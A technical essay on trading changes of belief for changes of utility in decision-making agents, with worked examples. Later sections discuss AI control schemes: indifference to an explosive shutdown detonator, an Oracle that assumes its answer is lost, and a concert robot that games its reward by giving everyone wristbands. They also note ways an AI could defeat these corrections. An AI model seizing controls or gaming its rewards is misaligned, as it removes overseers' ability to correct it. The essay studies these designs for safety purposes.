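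If several tables change, the factor for a world is the product of their ratios. The same rule applies when the arrows change. If the traveller came to believe that rain itself could cause a cancellation, rain would become a parent of the ferry node, and the factor would depend on the front, the rain and the ferry together. If a revision changes many tables, the factor can depend on most of the variables in the network, and the new utility node may need an arrow from nearly all of them.

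### Worlds with no probability

The ratio has P(w) in its denominator, so the exchange fails if the agent assigns zero probability to a world that the new beliefs allow. Suppose the traveller were certain that the ferry always runs when there is no front. Changing her utilities could not make her act as if a cancellation without a front had a probability of 0.1. A bet that paid only on that event would be worth nothing to her, whatever factor we applied to the prize, because the prize would still be multiplied by a probability of zero.

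The exchange works in the other direction, when the new beliefs rule out a world that the old ones allow. Our traveller gives cancellation without a front a probability of 0.1, and we can make her act as if it were impossible. We multiply her utility by 0 in worlds where there is no front and the company still cancels, and by 1/0.9 in worlds where there is no front and the ferry runs. The expected utility of the ferry rises to 6.8, above the 6.72 for walking, so she takes the ferry. The beliefs she keeps must therefore allow every world that the new beliefs allow, but they may also allow others.

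Baccelli explains this asymmetry. A state has no effect on any choice if its probability is zero or if every action has the same utility in it. Both cases lead to the same behaviour, so a constant utility can replace a probability of zero. The constant need not be zero. This also allows one exception to the requirement on the agent's beliefs. They can rule out a world without preventing the exchange if all the available actions are equally good there.

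Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove a version of this for agents that act over many steps. They use "reward" for the quantity that the agent maximises. If an agent cannot affect an event Z, and it receives a fixed reward c whenever Z happens and its usual reward otherwise, it behaves exactly as if it believed Z impossible. In the proof, the value of any plan is the probability of Z times c, plus the probability of not-Z times the plan's value for an agent that ruled Z out. Only this last value depends on the plan, so both agents rank all plans alike.

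Their example is a coin toss. An agent that is certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that thinks heads is quite possible but receives the same reward after heads whatever it bets, because its bet matters only if the coin lands tails. Similarly, the traveller would choose as if she were certain of a dry day if all wet days were equally good to her. Setting every utility in the rain to 0 gives expected utilities of 5.9 for walking, 4.15 for the ferry and 3.25 for staying. Dividing these by 0.59, the probability of a dry day, gives 10, 7.04 and 5.5, which are the expected utilities for a traveller certain that it will not rain. There is a separate difficulty about what either agent should do if the supposedly impossible event happens.

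### Evidence after the exchange

Replacing a change of belief with a change of utility would be of little use if the replacement stopped working as soon as the agent learned something. The forum post *Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?* gives an example in which this seems to happen. The founder of a company wants to maximise expected profit. She has a 10% chance of making $9 billion, but would feel more comfortable believing that she had a 90% chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $0.9 billion in both cases.

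The founder then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the company will succeed as if it will fail. Starting from 10%, the probability of success rises to 18%, and the expected profit to $1.64 billion. Starting from 90%, the probability rises only to 95%, and the expected profit to $0.95 billion. To get the correct expected profit of $1.64 billion with a prize of $1 billion, the founder would have to assign success a probability of 164%.

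The identity shows the founder's mistake. She believes her chance of success is 0.9 and wants to act as if it were 0.1. She has multiplied the payoff from success by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, which turns $9 billion into $1 billion, but she hasn't multiplied the payoffs she would get if the company fails by 0.9/0.1 = 9. This is easy to overlook because the company pays nothing if it fails, and multiplying zero by 9 doesn't change it. But her other options may be worth something in the worlds where her company would have failed, and the factor of 9 changes their value there.

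Suppose she could sell the idea now for $1.2 billion. After the evidence, an accurate founder would keep the company, because $1.64 billion is more than $1.2 billion. The founder who rescaled only the prize would compare $0.95 billion with $1.2 billion and sell. If she rescales both branches, the sale is worth 1.2/9 in the worlds where the company would succeed and 1.2 × 9 where it would fail. With her belief now at 18/19, the sale has an expected value of

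18/19 × 1.2/9 + 1/19 × 1.2 × 9 = 0.69,

which is less than 0.95, so she keeps the company. After the evidence, the success branch has a weight of 18/19 × 1/9 = 2/19 and the failure branch a weight of 1/19 × 9 = 9/19. The ratio between them is 2/9, or 0.222, and these are the odds that an accurate founder would have reached. She never needs a probability above 1.

The same reasoning applies to any evidence e whose probability does not depend on the action. Writing r(w) for the probability ratio,

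P(w | e) × r(w) = P′(w | e) × P′(e) / P(e).

The last fraction is the same for every world and every action. After she learns e, all her expected utilities are therefore off by the same factor, which cannot affect her choice. So we don't need to adjust the new utilities when more evidence comes in, provided that we fixed the ratios for all the worlds at the start.

This holds even when the belief we want to reproduce comes from a wrong graph. The second traveller thinks rain and cancellations are unrelated, and on a wet morning she takes the ferry when she ought to stay. An agent with the correct beliefs would make the same mistake if it had these ratios in its utility function:

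| Rain | Ferry | Correct probability | Second traveller's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | cancelled | 0.149 | 0.090 | 0.61 |
| yes | runs | 0.261 | 0.320 | 1.23 |
| no | cancelled | 0.071 | 0.130 | 1.83 |
| no | runs | 0.519 | 0.460 | 0.89 |

On a wet morning, this agent knows that the ferry has only a 0.64 probability of running. But it now values a ferry that runs in the rain at 8 × 1.23 = 9.8, so boarding has an expected utility of 6.24, against 5.5 for staying. The agent therefore boards the ferry, though apparently for a different reason.

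The value of information also stays the same. If the traveller's probability of a front is 0.6, learning whether there is a front before she chooses would raise her expected utility from 5.5 to 6.66. With her old probability of 0.3 and the rescaled utilities, both figures are the same, so she would make the same effort to find out.

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives an example in which a change of utility only partly replaces a change of belief but can easily be mistaken for a full replacement. Two donors, April and Autumn, used to fund malaria prevention. They thought that research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had a 0.001% chance of success, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. April now puts the chance at 10%. Autumn still puts it at 0.001% but, having accepted a moral argument about future generations,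 now counts success as 100 trillion lives. Each expects the research to be worth a billion lives, and the post concludes that they will make the same funding decisions.

April and Autumn will make the same decisions until they learn more. Suppose they see evidence that is twice as likely if the research will work as if it will not. April's estimate of the research's value rises to 1.82 billion lives and Autumn's to 2 billion, so April would prefer a rival cause worth 1.9 billion and Autumn would not. To match April in every decision, Autumn would have to multiply the value of everything, including malaria prevention, by 10,000 in the worlds where the research works and by 0.9 in the worlds where it does not, and no moral argument about future generations would lead her to do that.

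The startup post raises two further objections to wrong probabilities that rescaling does not completely answer. First, changing one probability in a limited model of the world changes others, so the founder would have to trace the effects of her false 90% through everything else she believes. Second, people can adjust their probabilities to match observed frequencies, but the post's author knows of no method for learning a wrong probability together with a utility that compensates for it. The only method the author knows for getting the combination right is to get each of them right. Both objections are practical reasons to prefer accurate beliefs, but they don't show that the agent would choose differently after the exchange.

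### When the agent can affect the event

So far no action has changed the probability of X. Drop that condition, and the arbitrary zero of the utility scale begins to matter.

Take an agent to whom everything is equally good. X has a probability of 0.5 if it takes one action and 0.1 if it takes another. It should be indifferent between them, whatever it believes about X. Now double its utilities where X happens. If the constant utility was 0, doubling changes nothing and the agent stays indifferent. If the constant was 10, the two actions are worth

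- 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15
- 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11

and the agent now tries to bring X about. With a constant of −10 it would try to prevent X. All three constants represent the same preferences, so the doubling has created a motive out of the choice of scale. A change of belief would not have done this, since an agent with constant utility expects the same from both actions at any odds.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if, at every point in the agent's history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows from there. They use the example of a robot working at a concert to show what can happen when the policy can affect the probability. The robot first decides who gets an adult's wristband and later serves drinks. Half the people who arrive are adults, and a person's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult two times out of three. The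 robot loses 1 point if it asks for proof of age, and 1 point if a human, who checks 1% of cases, has to correct its decision. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

If the robot maximises only the door points, it gives wristbands to people who look old enough. If it maximises only the bar points, it serves people who have wristbands. Its owners want both behaviours. But if it maximises the sum, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns 0.99 points per person on average, while the careful policy earns about 0.50. The bar reward was supposed to depend on the wristband, which the robot controls.

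The zero point is again the problem. At the bar, a person with a wristband is worth 1 point to the robot, and a person without one is worth 0 because the robot's best move is to serve them nothing. If the robot also received 1 point for each person without a wristband, everyone would be worth the same at the bar. The small penalties at the door would then determine the robot's choice, and it would go back to judging people by appearance.

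Armstrong considers a general form of this remedy, which adds a constant to the utility of worlds with X so that, on average, X and not-X are equally good for the agent. He notes that the right constant depends on the agent's probability estimates, so a designer cannot simply multiply utilities from outside. He also notes that a balance on average may not last. Suppose the agent would lose 2 units of utility if someone it dislikes won a bet on a coin, and that person is equally likely to bet on heads or tails. Heads and tails are each worth −1 on average. Once the person bets on heads, heads is worth −2 and tails 0, so the agent has a reason to interfere with the coin. To prevent this, the designer would need a separate constant for every event that might come before X.

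If the aim is only to reproduce a change of belief, the probability ratio already contains a better remedy. When the agent's decision influences X, the decision is a parent of X, and the ratio must depend on it like any other parent:

ratio = P′(w | a) / P(w | a).

Doubling the odds of X now requires a different Ω for each action: 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 for one and 2 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.1 for the other. Dividing 15 by 1.5 and 11 by 1.1 both give 10, so the agent is indifferent again. For each action, the ratios average to 1 under the agent's own probabilities, so adding a constant to the original utilities adds the same constant to every expected utility.

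The drawback is that the utility of a world now depends on how likely the action made it. Baccelli describes the general case, in which both probabilities and utilities vary with the act, and shows that the two kinds of variation can cancel, so the agent's choices look like those of an ordinary agent with one set of beliefs. He argues that it would be arbitrary to let only the probabilities vary. For instance, a manager can make high profits more likely by working harder, but the effort also lowers the manager's utility.

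This remedy does not do everything Armstrong wanted. An agent with normalised ratios behaves like one that really holds the new beliefs, and such an agent may have good reasons to bring X about. Armstrong's balancing constants are meant to remove those reasons, which is a different aim from replacing a change of belief with a change of utility.

### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, asked Armstrong why changing an agent's beliefs would be dangerous but changing its utility function would be safe, if both lead to identical behaviour. He asked for a single case where the results differed. Without such a case, he thought it very unlikely that only one of the methods was safe.

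Armstrong's first answer concerned extreme cases, where the probability of X approaches zero. An agent that thinks "I am in an impossible world" seemed to him more dangerous than one that thinks "I am in a world I cannot improve or worsen". He then admitted that his real reason was that every proposal he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail, so changing the utility felt safer. Neither answer included the case Christiano had asked for.

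Armstrong later offered a better reason. A probability is tied to many others, such as the probability of X given Y, or of X and Y together. Anyone who changes one has to adjust the others to keep them consistent, and there are many ways to do this. Utilities have no such constraints, so they stay consistent when changed. But he also suspected that changing the agent's prior, its beliefs before any evidence, might amount to the same thing.

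Christiano replied that one normally makes X more probable by multiplying the probability of every world in which X is true by the same number. This also determines all the related probabilities. It has the same effect as observing evidence for X, and it matches Armstrong's change of utility. For example, doubling the traveller's odds of rain was enough to determine her probabilities for a front (0.40) and for a cancellation (0.26).

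Christiano was right about the question as he put it. If the agent cannot affect the event, the identity implies that changing its belief and changing its utility lead to the same choices, both before and after new evidence. If the agent can affect the event, simple doubling does lead to different choices, as the numbers 15 and 11 show, but the change of utility, rather than the change of belief, then introduces an unwanted motive.

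The two methods can still give different results if someone uses the agent's beliefs without its utilities. Suppose a friend with the traveller's original tastes asks her to choose for him. If we doubled her odds of rain, she tells him that the probability of rain is 0.58 and sends him to the ferry. If we doubled her utilities instead, she tells him it is 0.41 and sends him for a walk.

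## What are the ways to force a belief, and do they lead to the same choices?

Suppose we want the traveller to act as if rain were certain. We cannot replace her 0.41 probability of rain with 1 and leave her other beliefs unchanged. She assigns a probability of 0.149 to rain and a cancellation together, and 0.22 to a cancellation in any weather. If rain is certain, these two numbers must be equal. The founder in *Why can’t we use wrong probabilities in real life?* had the same problem, since her false 90% affected other things she believed. Some of the traveller's other beliefs have to change too, and there is more than one way to change them.

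### Conditioning or intervening

If the traveller conditions on rain, she considers a front and a ferry cancellation more likely, but if she treats the rain as an intervention, her beliefs about both don't change.

| Rain forced by | Front | Cancellation | Walk | Ferry | Stay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.66 | 0.363 | 2 | 5.09 | 5.5 | Stay |
| Intervention | 0.30 | 0.22 | 2 | 6.24 | 5.5 | Ferry |

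Both versions of the traveller are certain of rain and have the same utilities, yet they choose differently. Walking has the same value for both because its value depends only on the rain. The ferry's value differs because rain and cancellations have a common cause.

Conditioning gives the traveller the beliefs of someone who has heard a perfectly reliable forecast of rain, while intervention gives her the beliefs of someone who thinks it will rain whether or not a front arrives. Both versions are valid, so we have to decide which one we meant by "acting as if rain were certain".

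We can also force rain to have some probability q below 1. With conditioning, she mixes two sets of beliefs, giving weight q to those she would have after learning of rain and weight 1 − q to those she would have after learning of a dry day. Philosophers call this Jeffrey conditionalisation, after Richard Jeffrey. With intervention, she gives rain the probability q both with a front and without one. The expected utilities are

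- Walk: 10 − 8q with either method
- Ferry: 7.04 − 1.94q with conditioning, 6.24 with intervention
- Stay: 5.5

With either method, she walks when q is low and switches to the ferry when q reaches about 0.49 (conditioning) or 0.47 (intervention). Under conditioning she switches again, to staying, at about 0.79, while under intervention she keeps choosing the ferry. The two methods therefore lead to nearly the same choices until the forced belief is strong.

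Both methods give the same results for a variable without parents. If we force a front instead of rain, there is no arrow to remove and no cause to infer, so both give 2.8 for walking, 4 for the ferry and 5.5 for staying.

### Holding the odds in place

An agent with a forced belief keeps receiving evidence, so we need a rule for handling it. In November 2015, Armstrong compared three such rules in a follow-up to *Utility vs Probability*. Let X be the event, and suppose we want odds of k to 1 in its favour, a probability of q = k/(k + 1). All probabilities and expected utilities below are conditional on the evidence so far.

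One rule is to *fix the odds*. The agent works out what each action is worth with X and without X, and mixes the two values in constant proportions:

q × EU(a | X) + (1 − q) × EU(a | not X).

This is the conditioning method from above, which the agent applies afresh after each observation with the same q.

Another is to *multiply the odds*. The agent keeps its own probability of X but gives the worlds with X a weight of k:

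k × P(X) × EU(a | X) + P(not X) × EU(a | not X).

Here k multiplies the agent's odds instead of setting a target for them. If the agent thinks a coin is fair and k is 3, it acts on odds of 3 to 1 for heads. If it later learns that the coin lands tails three times as often as heads, it acts on even odds.

The last rule is to *fix the table*. Let h stand for the values of some variables that come before X and tell the agent everything relevant about it, so that once the agent knows h, neither its evidence nor its action changes the probability of X. These could describe the whole history of the world up to X, or only its immediate surroundings. In a Bayesian network, the parents of X will often do. The agent judges h accurately but assumes that X has probability q whatever h is:

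Σ P(h) × (q × EU(a | h, X) + (1 − q) × EU(a | h, not X)).

For the traveller, this means writing q in both rows of the rain table, which is the intervention method.

Armstrong's test case has two biased coins. Suppose coin A lands heads 99% of the time and coin B 1% of the time, and each is equally likely to be in use. We want the agent to act as if the odds of heads were 3 to 1. It then sees evidence that would lead an accurate agent to raise its probability of coin A from 0.5 to 0.9.

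| Agent | Coin A, before | Heads, before | Coin A, after | Heads, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Fixes the odds | 0.745 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Multiplies the odds | 0.745 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fixes the table | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Before they see the evidence, the agents that fix or multiply the odds infer that coin A is probably in use, because they now consider heads more likely. They would also draw conclusions about whoever chose the coin and anything that influenced that person. The agent that fixes the table makes no such inferences, so it is wrong only about the toss and its consequences.

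Learning that coin A is in use would normally make heads almost certain. The agent that fixes the odds hardly changes its belief about the coin, because its rule caps the probability of heads at 0.75. The agent that multiplies the odds updates normally, apart from its extra factor of 3.

The three rules are equivalent when the probability of X is the same whatever happened earlier and whatever the agent does. P(X) is then constant, so multiplying the odds by k is the same as fixing them at k × P(X) / P(not X). Fixing the table also gives the same values, because the earlier variables carry no information about X. Rain doesn't meet this condition, because it depends on the front.

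### Which rules an agent could keep

Armstrong considered an agent's goal stable if the agent maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. He expected agents with unstable goals to become expected utility maximisers over time. By this test, an agent with a stable goal cannot fix a probability at a value between 0 and 1.

In the coin example, suppose the agent is offered a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, and the sale goes through only if coin A is in use. Before the agent knows which coin it is, it gives "coin A and heads" a probability of 0.7425 and "coin A and tails" 0.0025, so it agrees to pay up to 0.997 for the ticket if the coin turns out to be A. When it learns that the coin is A, its rule resets the probability of heads to 0.75, and it no longer wants the ticket at the price it accepted. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to stop using the rule.

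The agent that multiplies the odds values the ticket at 0.997 both before and after it learns which coin is in use, and the agent that fixes the table values it at 0.75 both times. Each behaves like an agent with accurate beliefs and different utilities. To imitate multiplied odds, we multiply utilities by k in the worlds with X. To imitate a fixed table, we multiply them by q / P(X | h) in the worlds with X, and by (1 − q) / P(not X | h) in the others. If rain is to be certain for the traveller, these factors are 1/0.9 for a wet day with a front, 1/0.2 for a wet day without one and 0 for every dry day. The ferry then has an expected utility of

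0.27 × (1/0.9) × 4 + 0.14 × (1/0.2) × 7.2 = 6.24,

as it did under intervention. Imitating conditioning takes just two factors, 1/0.41 for wet days and 0 for dry ones, and her utility function need not mention the front.

An agent that fixes the table goes wrong once X has happened, because it then sees direct evidence of X and the earlier variables no longer contain all the relevant information. For example, the traveller would still assign rain probability q while standing in sunshine. An agent with the altered utilities avoids this because it updates its beliefs about rain in the ordinary way.

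Multiplying the odds has a different weakness. A reader of Armstrong's comparison objected that the formula leaves out a normalising factor, which gives the agent a strong incentive to distort X. The reader suggested that the agent condition on an imaginary biased coin instead. To double the odds of rain, we imagine a coin that always lands heads on a wet day and lands heads half the time on a dry one, and we tell the traveller that it landed heads. The chance of heads is 0.41 + 0.59/2 = 0.705, so her probability of rain rises to 0.41/0.705 = 0.58. An agent already calculates this way whenever it makes an observation, so the method adds almost nothing to its design.

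The incentive arises when the agent does not divide by 0.705. It then multiplies the value of each action by the chance that the imaginary coin lands heads, so an agent with positive utilities gains by making X more likely. This is another form of the earlier problem of the arbitrary zero.

Armstrong wrote that, for multiplied odds, whether to change the beliefs or the utilities is arguably a matter of taste. He preferred accurate probabilities because the agent might use them to learn, false probabilities might interfere with its attempts to improve itself, and an agent with accurate probabilities might be easier to correct.

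### Probability zero

Fixing the odds does give a stable agent when q is exactly 0 or 1. The agent conditions once on X or on not-X, then maximises expected utility like any other agent. But no later evidence can change its mind about X, because updating multiplies the old probability by a factor, so a probability of zero stays zero.

Armstrong imagined an agent that assigns zero probability to the assassination of President Kennedy. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home. After the shooting, it would conclude that someone faked the films, the witnesses were deluded and the body belonged to a double. It would believe in a vast conspiracy and treat other conspiracy theories about the assassination as part of the deception, since they all agree that Kennedy died.

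As the agent reads more documents that support the assassination, its predictions approach those of an agent that accepts it. Suppose the agent starts with two explanations, and each new document either supports the assassination or contradicts it. If there was no assassination and no deception, a document has a 1% chance of supporting the assassination. If there was a perfect conspiracy, the chance is 99%. The conspiracy starts with odds of one in a million, and each supporting document multiplies these odds by 99. After three such documents, the two explanations are about equally likely. After four, the agent gives a 98% chance that the next document will support the assassination, while an agent that accepts the assassination might predict 99%.

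If the agent investigates thoroughly and never finds a conspirator, it may also give up on the conspiracy and find an incredible coincidence to be the better explanation, such as Oswald missing and the president's head exploding at the same moment from natural causes. The agent then looks for other miracles, finds none, and settles on a single miracle that left no trace. It is still wrong about what happened in 1963, but its expectations about the future are almost the same as anyone else's.

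This recovery is possible only if the agent gives a positive probability to some explanation of the evidence. Otherwise, it has no beliefs left to rescale. When the agent does recover, the forced belief eventually stops influencing its actions, so a designer could not rely on a single false fact to control it forever.

Armstrong called the miracle a "scrambling point". Two different pasts, one with an assassination and one without, lead to the same future. He wanted the opposite for a forced belief, which should change what the agent expects in the future and leave its picture of the past alone. If B is an event before X and A is an event after it, the condition is

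P(B | X) ≈ P(B), while P(A | X) may differ from P(A).

He had in mind an "Oracle", an AI that only answers questions and assumes its answer will be lost and never read. It should plan on this assumption without concluding that something strange must already have happened to its readers. His solution was to make the loss of the answer depend on something random, such as noise on a wire or a quantum measurement, so that the agent could learn nothing about the past from the loss.

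Conditioning the traveller's beliefs on rain fails this test, because it raises her probability of a front from 0.3 to 0.66. Conditioning on a front passes, because a front has no causes in her network. When an event passes, conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same result.

The Oracle needs stricter randomness than the agent that denies the Kennedy assassination. That agent will return to normal predictions in any world that is complex and random enough. The Oracle works as intended only if the random event has the same probabilities in every realistic past. If the Oracle could detect a pattern in the noise, it would start drawing conclusions about its past.

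### When the impossible seems to happen

Armstrong had earlier suggested that an agent in a world it considers impossible might be more dangerous than one in a world it cannot improve or worsen. We can compare the two using two versions of the traveller. One assigns zero probability to rain. The other has accurate beliefs but a utility of 0 for everything that can happen on a wet day. Both would plan to walk tomorrow. In the morning, both see water running down the window.

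Suppose the window misleads her once in a thousand mornings, perhaps because a neighbour is using a hose. The version that rules out rain concludes that it must be the hose and goes for her walk. The version with constant utility gives rain a probability of 0.9986, but her utility if it rains is the same whatever she does, so only the 0.0014 chance of no rain affects her choice. Her expected utilities are 0.0144 for walking, 0.0101 for the ferry and 0.0079 for staying, so she walks too, and both versions get wet.

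The same thing would happen to an Oracle with a constant utility whenever someone reads its message. After seeing a reader, it would act on the slight chance that the message was lost and the reader recovered it some other way, while knowing that this is almost certainly false. The design is therefore useful only until someone reads the message, after which the designers can switch the Oracle off or reset it.

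The two versions really differ if the window can never mislead her and she sees rain through it. The version that rules out rain gave this observation a probability of zero, so conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero, and her beliefs are undefined. The version with constant utility knows that it is raining, but all her options are worth 0, so she may choose any of them.

A forced probability can cause delusions even if it isn't exactly zero. If we force the probability of rain down to 0.0001 and the window misleads her once in a thousand mornings, then after seeing the water she still thinks the chance of rain is only 9%. The agent will distrust its senses whenever the forced probability is well below the chance that they are mistaken. Armstrong advised giving the agent some sensible goal soon after X, before the delusions matter.

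In a separate exchange, he argued that a false prior and a change of utility are the same only in the extreme case of zero. An agent that starts with a probability of 2/3 for heads will move towards 1/2 as it studies a fair coin, but an agent with doubled utilities in the worlds with heads will act on 2/3 however much data it sees. This is true if the prior is about the coin itself. If the agent thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair and that it lands heads five times in six, evidence will soon correct it. But if we instead double the prior weight of every world in which one particular future toss lands heads, the agent will keep that factor of 2 for that toss however many others it observes. This second false belief matches the doubled utilities exactly, so the difference he described is between two false beliefs and doesn't depend on whether we change beliefs or utilities.

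### Two constructions for indifference

*Utility vs Probability* describes Armstrong's earlier work on indifference as the limit in which the odds of an event go to zero or infinity. In the oldest version, *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined people guarding an AI with explosives and a detonator. An AI that wants to avoid destruction has a reason to seize the detonator before it disobeys, but if it is indifferent to the explosion, seizing the detonator only complicates its plans.

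To produce this indifference without understanding the AI's goals, the designers let the explosion depend on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. They group together all the worlds that share the same history up to X. In each group, U₁ is the expected utility of the worlds where X happens and U₀ that of the worlds where it does not. The new utility function v is

- v(w) = u(w) if X does not happen
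- v(w) = u(w) − U₁ + U₀ if X happens.

In every group, the worlds with X are now worth U₀ on average, the same as the worlds without X. The probability of X therefore doesn't affect the AI's decisions before X, and it decides as it would if X had no chance of happening.

We can apply this to the traveller, with rain as X. The history up to the rain includes her decision and whether there is a front. On wet days, we add a correction of −2 + 10 = 8 to the utility of walking, which raises it from 2 to 10. The ferry needs no correction, because cancellations are independent of rain given whether there is a front. Her expected utilities are then 10 for walking, 6.24 for the ferry and 5.5 for staying.

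These are the values for an *intervention* that keeps the day dry. Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 method gives the agent a constant reward whenever the event happens. For the traveller, this method led to 10, 7.04 and 5.5, which are the values for *conditioning* on a dry day. She walks in both cases. But if the coast path were closed and staying were worth 6.5, she would stay under the 2010 construction and take the ferry under the 2017 one. The two constructions agree when X is independent of everything that comes before it, as it is in Armstrong's 2010 paper.

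The 2010 and 2017 constructions also have different effects once the event has happened. Suppose the traveller puts off her decision until the morning and wakes to rain. The 2010 construction has added the same constant to all her options, so she still prefers staying (5.5) to taking the ferry (5.09). Under the 2017 construction, she has no preference among her options. An AI built with the 2010 construction would not try to prevent X, and would still have its original goals after X happened.

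Armstrong pointed out several weaknesses of the construction. If the AI discovers in advance that X is certain to happen, U₀ becomes an average over worlds with zero probability, which is again zero divided by zero. A quantum measurement makes this less likely. People are also unlikely to manage to sort all possible worlds by their history. The AI could do it better, but letting it do so is risky. A rough sorting is enough to begin with, because the AI can refine it later without invalidating earlier calculations. An AI that rewrites itself would probably keep the correction, but it might defeat the correction's purpose in other ways, for instance by giving disobedience a higher utility in worlds where X never comes up.

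The 2017 construction doesn't require sorting histories, but the agent must be unable to affect the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply it to the concert robot that gave everyone a wristband. The robot's reward now depends on its behaviour only in cases that a human checks, so it acts as if a human will always check. In those cases, the human corrects any wrong wristband, so the robot gains nothing by giving one to a teenager. It gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults, even though it knows that nobody will check 99% of them.

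Armstrong and O'Rourke also require designers to use the agent's own probabilities in all these calculations, where they differ from the true ones. In another of their methods, which resembles the 2010 correction, an agent that switches from one reward function to another receives extra reward equal to the future reward it would otherwise have lost. They warn that this extra reward is unstable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. And since its size depends on the agent's own estimates, an agent that could tamper with how it makes those estimates might be able to give itself more.

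## Can a change of utility be replaced by a change of belief?

A change of belief can sometimes replace a change of utility, but often it cannot. Changing the probability of a world changes how much that world counts in a decision. A change of utility can make the worse action in that world the better one, which a change of probability can never do.

A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* gave a small model that covers both replacing a change of utility with a change of belief and the reverse. Armstrong let utility depend on any event, such as rain, but in the commenter's model it depends only on the outcome the agent gets. This restriction also makes it harder to replace a change of belief with a change of utility.

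### Worlds, outcomes and two actions

The model has n possible worlds with prior probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and m outcomes with utilities u₁, …, uₘ. The agent chooses between action 1 and action 0. In each world, each action leads to the outcomes with certain probabilities, and a matrix M records the differences:

Mᵢⱼ = P(outcome j | world i, action 1) − P(outcome j | world i, action 0).

If we multiply each entry in row i by the utility of its outcome and add the results, we get (Mu)ᵢ, the utility of action 1 minus the utility of action 0 in world i.

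Before it chooses, the agent runs an experiment and observes some result o. Write lᵢ(o) for the probability of o in world i. (The commenter wrote this the wrong way round, as the probability of the world given o, which would count the prior twice.) By Bayes' rule, the agent's new probability for world i is proportional to pᵢ × lᵢ(o), so the overall lead of action 1 is proportional to

Σ pᵢ × lᵢ(o) × (Mu)ᵢ = Σ lᵢ(o) × [pᵢ × (Mu)ᵢ].

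This sum depends on the experiment only through l, and on the agent's beliefs and utilities only through the product in square brackets. These n products, which we call weighted leads, therefore determine the agent's choice in every experiment. Two agents always make the same choices if their weighted leads are equal or differ only by a common positive factor.

If action 1 is better in some worlds and worse in others, agents that always make the same choices must have weighted leads in the same proportions. Suppose an agent has a weighted lead of 4 in one world and −2 in another, and an experiment rules out all other worlds. The agent is indifferent exactly when the experiment's result is twice as likely in the second world as in the first, so the ratio of 4 to 2 can be inferred from its choices. If one action is better in every world, the agent always takes it, whatever the sizes of the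 leads.

### From beliefs to utilities over outcomes

Suppose the agent keeps the prior p and we want it to act on p′. We need a new utility function u′ with

(Mu′)ᵢ = (p′ᵢ / pᵢ) × (Mu)ᵢ

in every world, up to a common positive factor. The fraction is the probability ratio from before. When utility could depend on the world, we could adjust each world separately. Now the same outcome can occur in several worlds and must have the same utility in all of them.

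Suppose a doctor has one medicine and is considering two possible diagnoses, A and B. The medicine raises the chance of recovery by 0.5 in patients with A and lowers it by 0.3 in patients with B. The only outcomes are recovery and no recovery, so the rows of M are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.3, 0.3). Recovery has utility 1 and no recovery has utility 0.

| | Diagnosis A | Diagnosis B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of giving the medicine | 0.5 | −0.3 |
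| Old probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Old weighted lead | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| New probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| New weighted lead | 0.15 | −0.21 |

With the old beliefs, the doctor gives the medicine unless a test result favours B by more than 10 to 9. With the new beliefs, she gives it only if the result favours A by more than 7 to 5. No utility function over the two outcomes can reproduce this change. If recovery is worth d more than no recovery, the old weighted leads become 0.20d and −0.18d, and their ratio is the same for any positive d. A doctor who cares ten times as much about recovery therefore needs the same evidence before she gives the medicine.

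We can reproduce the change if we count recovery from A and recovery from B as different outcomes. We then multiply the benefit of recovering from A by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the benefit of recovering from B by 0.7/0.6 = 1.17, which gives weighted leads of 0.15 and −0.21.

The doctor's difficulty is that she has too few outcomes. Each row of M is the difference between two probability distributions, so its entries sum to zero and adding a constant to every utility changes none of the leads. With m outcomes we therefore have only m − 1 numbers to adjust. To imitate every possible new prior, we have to be able to adjust the leads in all n worlds independently, so we need at least n + 1 outcomes. (This assumes that each action is better in some world and that the two never tie.)

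The commenter correctly said that M must be right-invertible, which means that for any list of leads, some choice of utilities produces it. This condition fails when worlds outnumber outcomes, and some changes of belief then have no equivalent among utilities over outcomes. The commenter mistakenly expected most practical cases to meet the condition because there are usually more worlds than outcomes.

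The traveller is in this position even if she only has to choose between walking and the ferry. Rain and cancellation give four kinds of day, and she has four outcomes: a dry walk, a wet walk, a ferry that runs and a cancelled one. To have the same effect as doubling her odds of rain, a change of utility would have to double the gap between a running and a cancelled ferry from 8 to 16 on wet days and leave it at 8 on dry ones. Her utility for the ferry does not depend on the rain, so the gap must be the same on both. If the outcomes recorded whether she made the crossing in the rain, there would be five of them, and a change of utility could replace the change of belief.

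The exchange can fail even when there are enough outcomes. When the forecast raised her probability of a front from 0.3 to 0.6, the ratios of new to old probability were 2 with a front and 4/7 without one. Two days that differ only in whether there is a front have the same outcomes, so any utility over outcomes gives walking the same advantage on both days. The exchange requires one advantage to be 3.5 times the other. Adding outcomes helps only if they record whether there is a front.

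The founder who believed in a 90% chance of success, but wanted to act as if it were 10%, does have enough outcomes if her only alternative is to sell the idea for $1.2 billion. There are then two worlds and three outcomes: $9 billion, nothing, and the sale price. If their utilities are 2.07, −9.6 and 1.2, her exaggerated aversion to failure offsets her underestimate of its probability. Keeping the company has an expected utility of 0.9, so she sells, as an accurate founder would. After evidence that is twice as likely if the company will succeed as if it will fail, keeping it has an expected utility of 1.45, so she keeps it, as the accurate founder would.

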